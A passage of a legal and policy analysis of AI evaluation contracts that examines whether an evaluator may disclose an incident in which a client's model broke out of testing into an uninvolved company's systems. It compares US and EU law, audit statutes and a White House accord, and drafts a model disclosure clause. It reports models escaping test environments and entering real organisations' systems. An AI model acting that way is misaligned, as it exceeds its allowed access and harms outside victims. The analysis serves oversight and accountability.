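The evaluator in the earlier example learned from its logs that a client's unreleased model had entered an uninvolved company's systems. It told the client, but weeks later the client had told no one else. Suppose that no one has died or been injured, that the model took some personal data, and that the contract has no exception for public safety.

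| Audience | In California | In an EU country |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | The contract probably requires a prompt report | The same |
| A public authority | No duty to report. Staff have some protection, but the evaluator has little | No duty to report. Staff have strong protection if they suspect a breach of a relevant EU law |
| The affected company | Probably a breach of contract, with a reasonable public-policy defence | Uncertain, and dependent on national law |
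| The press or the public | A breach of contract, with a weak defence | Protected in an emergency or after an authority fails to act |

In California, an evaluator must answer if an authority uses its legal powers to demand information. The state's attorney general issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in autumn 2026, according to Nolan, and could send one to an evaluator. The evaluator's contract would probably require it to notify its client before answering, where the law allows. Whatever it has promised the client, the evaluator must not mislead the investigators or destroy the logs.

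The evaluator may also volunteer a report through the state's public channel. SB 53 lets members of the public report critical incidents, but it does not give an evaluator immunity from a claim under its NDA. The break-in may not even count as a critical incident, because it caused no injury. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a truthful report to the authorities, but the evaluator would be relying on public policy rather than a clear statutory right.

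An employee of the evaluator is in a somewhat better position. If she reasonably suspects that the developer has broken the law, she can describe the incident to the police or the FBI in confidence, and 1833(b) protects her from a trade-secret claim. Section 1102.5 should also stop her employer from punishing her for reporting it. But that section doesn't stop the developer from ending its contract with the evaluator, which would hurt her colleagues and perhaps leave her without a job. She would be wise to speak to a lawyer first, which the immunity also allows.

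No American statute described here clearly lets the evaluator warn the affected company. An evaluator that does so anyway should disclose only what the company needs to know: when the break-in happened, which systems the intruder reached, how it got in and what it took. The warning needn't name the client or the model, or reveal how well the model did in the test. A narrow warning is easier to defend after *Cafasso*, and the developer would struggle to show that it lost anything except the ability to keep the incident quiet.

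The evaluator shouldn't give the same facts to a newspaper unless it is prepared for a lawsuit. A court might accept that secrecy was wrong while a victim remained exposed, but it would ask why a private warning wasn't enough. If the victim has announced the break-in, the evaluator can repeat what is public, but it still can't add that its client's model was responsible.

In an EU country, the evaluator's employee could report to the AI Office or a national authority if she reasonably believed that the developer had failed to report a serious incident. The theft of personal data makes that belief more plausible. Since the model is unreleased, the developer might have had no duty under the AI Act, but she would still be protected if her belief was reasonable when she reported. The affected company's own duty to notify the data-protection regulator would begin once it learned of the breach.

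She could go public if the authority took no appropriate action in time. She could do so at once if she had reasonable grounds to think there was imminent danger, for example because the model had left working credentials online where anyone could use them. She should still reveal only what is necessary to expose the breach, since the Directive doesn't protect an unrelated disclosure about how the developer built the model.

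The Directive doesn't protect a private warning to the affected company, because the warning is neither a report to an authority nor a public disclosure. A separate EU law on trade secrets offers a defence to people who reveal wrongdoing to protect the general public interest. That defence might cover the warning, but it wouldn't necessarily defeat a contract claim. The safer course is to tell the authority and ask it to warn the company immediately.

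These European rights may also be less useful because many developers are in California and their contracts may send disputes to courts there. The Directive does not let people waive their rights by contract, but an American judge applying California law might not enforce that rule. An evaluation company with staff in Dublin and a contract governed by California law could still have to defend a lawsuit in San Francisco, even though its employees have the right to speak.

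## Proposed rules for evaluation contracts

An evaluator could avoid much of this legal uncertainty by agreeing with its client in advance on when it may disclose an incident. Evaluators, researchers and governments have proposed several rules that would change evaluation contracts.

| Proposal | Term it changes | Who enforces it | Who has adopted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum terms for evaluators | Access and publication review | Evaluators, by refusing work that falls short | A group of evaluators has drawn up a standard |
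| Pooled funding | Who pays the evaluator | The fund's managers | No known adopter |
| Publishing the terms | The secrecy of the contract itself | The evaluator, if its contract gives it the right | OpenAI and Anthropic, in particular agreements |
| Reporting standards | What a report has to contain | Nobody, unless a contract or law cites the standard | Voluntary |
| Safe harbours | The developer's right to sue or close accounts | Courts, if the promise is binding | Some developers in part, and signatories of the EU code of practice |
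| Coordinated disclosure | How long a developer can delay publication | The evaluator, by publishing when the time runs out | Many software companies, and signatories of the EU code |

### Minimum terms and who pays

An evaluator that negotiates alone is in a weak position, because the developer can hire a competitor that asks for less. If most evaluators insist on the same terms, the developer has fewer alternatives. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of organisations that test AI models, has drawn up a shared standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for an evaluator's access, independence and transparency.

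No regulator enforces such a standard, so a developer that dislikes the terms can hire an evaluator outside the group. But developers hire outside evaluators partly to make their safety claims believable, and a favourable report is less convincing if the evaluator has to admit that the work did not meet a minimum standard that readers know about.

Governments could help evaluators negotiate these terms through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In July the network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) described third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of AI. If the members recommended contract terms as well as testing methods, an evaluator could cite the recommendation in a negotiation. Developers would probably prefer to keep more discretion.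 The Frontier Model Forum (2025), their industry body, describes practices for using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves each company to decide when that is.

Minimum contract terms still leave evaluators dependent on fees from the companies they assess. To end that dependence, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that the largest AI companies pay into a common fund.

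Under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum would start the fund with initial money from its founding members. Those companies would then jointly pay every evaluator, so an evaluator that annoyed several of them might lose all its funding at once. Fixed budgets for several years and managers independent of the companies would reduce this risk, but evaluators would still depend on each developer for access.

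### Publishing the terms and the findings

Developers have agreed to disclose an evaluator's terms for individual projects. OpenAI let METR describe the scope of the Hugging Face investigation, and Anthropic promised to publish METR's access terms for its inquiry into the Claude incidents. A general rule would remove "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" from the definition of confidential information, at least for the terms that affect how readers should interpret a report: the dates and records covered, who chose them, any right to review or redact the text, and any right to withdraw silently.

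The evaluator can leave out prices and security arrangements, which a developer may want to keep confidential. A competitor or hacker seems less likely to benefit from learning that an investigation covered 18 days, or that the client could veto the report.

Other proposals concern the findings. STREAM, published in 2025, is a standard for what developers should report about their tests of dangerous capabilities. Its first version covers chemical and biological risks. Under the standard, developers should report how a test worked and how the model performed in enough detail for an outside expert to judge the result. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* goes further and recommends maximum transparency by default, with enough detail for other evaluators to repeat a test where feasible. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary, the paper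 still allows "selective disclosure", which means withholding material such as biological datasets and techniques for defeating safeguards.

An evaluator could write a standard like STREAM into its contract as a list of facts that the client may not remove during publication review. This would protect details such as the number of attempts a model had at each task. It would do less to ensure that incidents are disclosed, because a report can describe a hacking test thoroughly, including the score and the method, without mentioning that the model left the test and entered a real company's systems.

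### Safe harbours for independent researchers

A legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue a researcher who acts in good faith, and a technical safe harbour is a promise not to close the researcher's account. Someone who tests a released model needs both, because an account suspension can end the research without any lawsuit.

The Stanford brief on third-party research found that the main developers offered at best partial protection of this kind. Rumman Chowdhury told a workshop that in standard practice "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*. A safe harbour would let other people set tests without asking the company first.

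Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, and not to retaliate legally or technically over the findings. The evaluators must avoid disrupting the service, misusing personal data, endangering public safety and using their findings to make threats. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. The code is voluntary, so the European Commission can't fine a company just for breaking it, but it can enforce the AI Act's underlying duties.

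Developers fear that criminals will claim to be researchers. The EU's conditions partly address this because they depend on what people do with their access rather than what they call themselves. A developer can also ask researchers to register and keep logs, and offer a quick appeal to anyone whose account it closes by mistake.

None of this helps the evaluator in the hypothetical case much, because it was testing an unreleased model under an NDA. An ordinary safe harbour covers the research method but does not release the evaluator from a promise of confidentiality. To help, the safe harbour would also have to cover claims for breach of that promise.

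### Coordinated disclosure

Security researchers who find a flaw in software commonly tell the maker privately and give it a fixed period to act before they publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally allows 90 days. The deadline lets a company delay publication but not prevent it.

The EU's AI code generally bars signatories from delaying publication of an independent evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them. It allows longer delays in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk.

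A disclosure delay that suits a flaw may be too long for an incident. If a 30-business-day limit had started on 31 July, about when Irregular told Google of the Gemini break-ins, it would have expired around 11 September, only a week before Google confirmed the incidents. A 90-day limit would have lasted until late October.

A flaw in a widely used program may take months to repair, and publishing it early puts everyone who runs the program at risk. After a break-in, the affected organisation may need only hours or days to change its passwords and close the hole. After that, further secrecy mostly benefits the developer.

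Some weaknesses in AI models have no complete fix, which complicates the question of when evaluators should disclose them. A developer may retrain a model to refuse one dangerous request and find that a different wording still works. If evaluators had to wait for a full fix, they could never publish some findings. If they published the method for exploiting a weakness after a fixed period, whether or not it was fixed, they might help people misuse a model that was still on sale. They can avoid both outcomes by announcing the weakness on time and withholding the method for longer.

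### Illinois: annual audits from 2028

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it is the first state law to require the largest AI developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028. It applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which precedes the final text, sets out the contractual details. The developer chooses the auditor and may pay it, but neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment can't depend on the result. The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published under the law.

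In exchange, the developer may make the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking and copying, and impose "confidentiality requirements". The auditor's report goes to the developer, which must, within 30 days, publish a summary and a redacted copy and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The state also receives the redacted version under the signed law (DLA Piper, 2026). The engrossed text lets both offices request access to the report, but even then the developer may keep its redactions.

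A developer may redact information only to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as those concerns allow. "Confidential business information" can justify restrictions on the auditor's work but isn't a ground for redaction. A developer would therefore have trouble redacting the fact that its agents had broken into another company, because that fact, though embarrassing, is unlikely to be a trade secret.

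However, the fact might never reach the report. The engrossed text limits the audit to the section on safety frameworks, and DLA Piper reads the signed law the same way, although Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the developer's obligations under the Act. The duty to report incidents to the state is in another section. An auditor would presumably look at incidents anyway, because the framework has to describe how the developer identifies and responds to them. But the auditor would be checking whether the developer followed its own procedure, and a break-in that caused no injuries might not count as a critical safety incident under that procedure or the Act.

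The law also doesn't clearly let the auditor report an incident over its client's objection. Members of the public may report incidents to the state, but the law doesn't exempt such reports from the auditor's confidentiality requirements. Its ban on retaliation protects the developer's own employees who manage the risk of critical incidents. An auditor could argue that a developer may demand confidentiality only to protect the interests listed in the law, and that hiding an incident from the state protects none of them. That is a good argument, but the auditor would be making it after it had already reported the incident.

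The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Nobody else can sue under the law, so an auditor that lost its contract for being too thorough would have to persuade the attorney general to act.

### California: a register of auditors

California's governor signed two related bills in September 2026, CIO Dive reports. SB 813 requires a state agency to develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register and, from 2029, bars unregistered auditors from auditing the controls that companies need to comply with state law.

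Neither law requires a developer to hire anyone. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets a designated auditor accept market rates from the company it assesses, as long as payment doesn't depend on the result. The auditor must report to the state every year on its own methods, governance and funding, but it can redact parts of the report and doesn't have to mention incidents at its clients.

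When the agency sets its criteria under SB 813, it must consider whether an auditor is free from its client's control in reaching conclusions, "including, as appropriate, through contractual safeguards". The agency could use this provision to designate only auditors whose contracts include particular terms, such as a right to warn affected organisations. An auditor that wanted the state's designation could then tell its clients that it had to include those terms.

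Under AB 1405, a registered auditor gives its report to the company it audited, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The report must describe any material gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. Such a description would have been useful to readers of several reports discussed above. The auditor also keeps the supporting documents for at least 10 years, which would help if a fault in its equipment were discovered long after a test.

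The drafts collected in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) show that the legislature considered a rule that would have let auditors disclose a client's confidential information only with written permission or in listed cases, such as a subpoena, an official inquiry or a consultation with another auditor. The list didn't include warning a company that a client's model had attacked it. The legislature dropped the clause, so the statute neither forbids nor authorises such a warning, and the client's contract can forbid it.

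AB 1405 forbids auditors from stopping their employees from reporting violations, but only the auditor's violations of the registration law. It protects an employee who reports that her firm has a hidden conflict of interest, but not one who reports that a client's model escaped, unless the firm also broke the auditing rules.

Business groups opposed both bills as premature. BSA, which represents software companies, argued that SB 813 did not do enough to ensure that state-designated auditors were competent. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405, telling legislators that auditing had no objective standards yet and that a register without them would "breed distrust", according to Citizen Portal. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, who supported the bill, replied that businesses wouldn't work without audited financial statements.

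Ellerveld's comparison is a bit optimistic, because accountants largely agree on how to count money, while evaluators don't yet agree on how to measure a model's hidden abilities. This objection is weaker against disclosure rules, because a rule can require someone to tell a company it has been hacked even if there is no settled method for measuring hacking ability.

### The EU code and the White House accord

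The EU code expects signatories to use independent outside evaluators before releasing their riskiest models. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or if they look for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The developer chooses the evaluator, and the code doesn't create a fund to pay the evaluator.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The two-page accord creates no new regulatory requirements, but President Trump called it morally binding.

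Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so each company works with its own auditor. Under the clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee will "receive reports from" the auditors and ensure that the company fixes any problems. The quoted clauses don't mention publication.

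A direct line to the board is useful because it prevents executives from quietly burying a report. But directors have a duty to the company and may decide the company is better off if nobody else hears about an incident.

| Rule | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | Who receives the report | What may be removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, regardless of the result | The developer, then the public and the state | Information on five listed grounds |
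| California AB 1405 | The company under audit | Usually the same company | The same company | No rule, since publication isn't required |
| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants an audit | The developer may, regardless of the result | No rule for audit reports | Sensitive parts of the auditor's annual report on itself |
| EU code of practice | The developer | Not specified | The developer, and the EU's AI Office where confidentiality allows | Depends on the contract and EU rules |
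| White House accord | The developer | Not specified | A committee of the developer's board | Not specified |

None of the five clearly lets an auditor report an incident over the client's objection. The EU's whistleblower rules may protect an auditor's staff, but the code doesn't give the auditing company the right to report, so a contract would have to grant it.

### A model clause

A clause like the following, in plain words, would tell the evaluator in the hypothetical case what to do about the break-in it found:

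1. If the evaluator has good reason to believe that a model has entered or damaged an outside organisation's systems, it must tell the developer at once. Unless the developer proves within 24 hours that it has warned the organisation, the evaluator must do so. The warning gives the date, the systems reached, the way in and any data taken or changed. It need not name the developer or the model.
2. The evaluator may report the incident to a suitable public authority at any time, and must do so within 72 hours if the developer hasn't. It may name the developer and answer the authority's questions.
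3. After 14 days, the evaluator may announce that the incident happened, when it happened, whose model was responsible, how many organisations it reached and whether they know. After 45 days, it may publish its full findings about the incident. The authority or an affected organisation can delay either step by up to 30 days, but the developer can't.
4. The developer may remove only instructions that would help somebody repeat an attack, personal data, the name of an affected organisation that hasn't agreed to publicity, and secrets of model design that readers don't need in order to understand the incident. An arbitrator named in the contract settles any dispute within five working days. Until then, the evaluator may publish the rest and mark the gap.
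5. The developer may suspend a test to prevent harm or a leak. It may not end the contract, withhold payment, reduce access or sue because of a disclosure that this clause allows. If it ends or declines to renew the contract within a year of such a disclosure, it must give a written reason, which the evaluator may publish.
6. The evaluator may warn any other client exposed to the same fault. This clause overrides every other confidentiality term and continues after the contract ends. An affected organisation may enforce its right to a warning.

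The first two parts impose duties because a right to speak would still leave the evaluator exposed to the pressure described earlier. If only the developer could enforce these duties, it could also waive them, so the last part lets the affected organisation enforce them too.

A 24-hour deadline will produce some false alarms. An evaluator may see an unfamiliar address in a log, warn its owner and learn the next day that the machine was part of the test. The owner has lost a few hours, but an intruder with working passwords can do a lot of damage in the weeks a full investigation might take. The warning can state that the evaluator hasn't confirmed the break-in.

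Two weeks should usually be enough for the developer to check the basic facts and publish its own account first. Anthropic needed six days after identifying its three incidents. The full findings take longer because, as Anthropic discovered, early explanations of why a model did something can be wrong.

The clause covers only incidents. An evaluator that finds a worrying ability in a model, without any break-in, would need a separate right to publish. That right would come with a longer delay and perhaps the four grounds that Anthropic accepted for its outside research projects. Developers might well resist this right more strongly, since evaluation findings are far more common than incidents and may reveal more about a product.

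### A dangerous technical detail

Suppose the model entered the company through a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. The company and the software's maker both need to know exactly how the model got in. If the evaluator publishes that information after 45 days and the maker hasn't fixed the flaw, thousands of other companies may suffer the same attack.

The fourth part lets the developer remove the method of the break-in from the public version, but not the fact that it happened. The evaluator could announce that a model had exploited an unknown flaw without naming the software, because the name alone would tell attackers where to look.

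The clause allows the evaluator to warn the affected organisation, the authorities and other exposed clients, but not the software's maker. The parties should extend this list to anyone who has to repair the flaw. The evaluator could also ask the authorities to pass the details on, though that would take longer.

A developer might claim that nearly everything about a cyber incident would help an attacker. The arbitrator would settle such disputes and would need to understand computer security, because someone with no technical background might accept too many of the developer's claims. In a biological test, where the dangerous part could be a short list of steps, the arbitrator would also need permission to see the hazardous information. The parties should choose a qualified arbitrator before the evaluation begins.

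### A fault shared by several clients

The incidents in Irregular's test environments show how the clause could have worked. Anthropic told Irregular about its incidents on 27 July, and Irregular had notified OpenAI and Google by about the end of the month. If all four developers had signed the clause and the last of them was notified on 31 July, Irregular could have announced the total on 14 August, the day it published a post implying that every affected customer had spoken publicly. The public would then have learned about Google's incidents five weeks earlier than it did.

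After two weeks, the clause also removes the problem of identification by exclusion, because Google's name would no longer have been confidential. Google would have had those 14 days to give its own account.

The clause works less well if one client has an older contract without it. If three developers agreed to an announcement but a fourth's contract forbade it, a total of "at least three" would suggest that the evaluator knew of more. Evaluators would need the clause in all their contracts before they could rely on it. Each contract should also permit the client to receive such warnings, which Anthropic's published terms might not allow.

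An evaluator may also have its own reasons for silence, as Irregular did, and so may not use its right to make an announcement. The duties in the first two parts would still require warnings to the affected organisations and an authority, and each developer could publish what its own model had done. For faults in an evaluator's equipment, the parties could also require a public notice after 14 days.

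### A developer that would rather not be evaluated

The most serious objection to the clause is that a developer can refuse to sign it and hire a more accommodating evaluator, or none. An evaluator that never sees a developer's logs can't warn anyone about what is in them.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose that ten developers each have one break-in a year that only an outside evaluator would notice. If six developers accept the full clause, evaluators warn six affected organisations and the public can learn of all six cases. If nine would accept a weaker clause that provides for private warnings and reports to an authority but not publication, evaluators warn nine organisations, but the public may not learn of any of the cases.

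The weaker version protects more of the immediate victims. The full version lets the public judge the industry and lets companies that weren't attacked learn from the cases. An evaluator that can't get all the terms it wants should therefore give up some publication rights first and keep the right to warn affected organisations. A developer would find it awkward to explain an objection to such warnings. Once warned, those organisations can usually speak publicly about the attack themselves, as Hugging Face did, although they may not know whose model attacked them if the warning omits the developer's name.

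A developer could also sign the clause and then share less information. If it gave the evaluator only a summary of each test, with no network logs, the evaluator would rarely discover a break-in. A contract that grants disclosure rights therefore also needs to guarantee a minimum level of access and the right to tell readers what the developer withheld.

Public rules can make it harder for developers to refuse outside evaluation. Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an auditor from 2028, and to state in a report on each new model how much outside evaluators were involved. Customers and journalists could then ask why a company had used none. But the law lets the developer choose its auditor and impose confidentiality requirements, so a reluctant company could comply by hiring an auditor that is unlikely to speak publicly.

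Illinois could close that gap by adding a sentence to the law stating that no confidentiality requirement may prevent an auditor from warning an affected organisation or reporting an incident to the state. California could make the same protection a condition of designation under SB 813, though developers there could still avoid it by hiring an auditor without the designation. A rule like the one proposed for Illinois would give every auditor the same right, so a developer would gain nothing by looking for one that had waived it.
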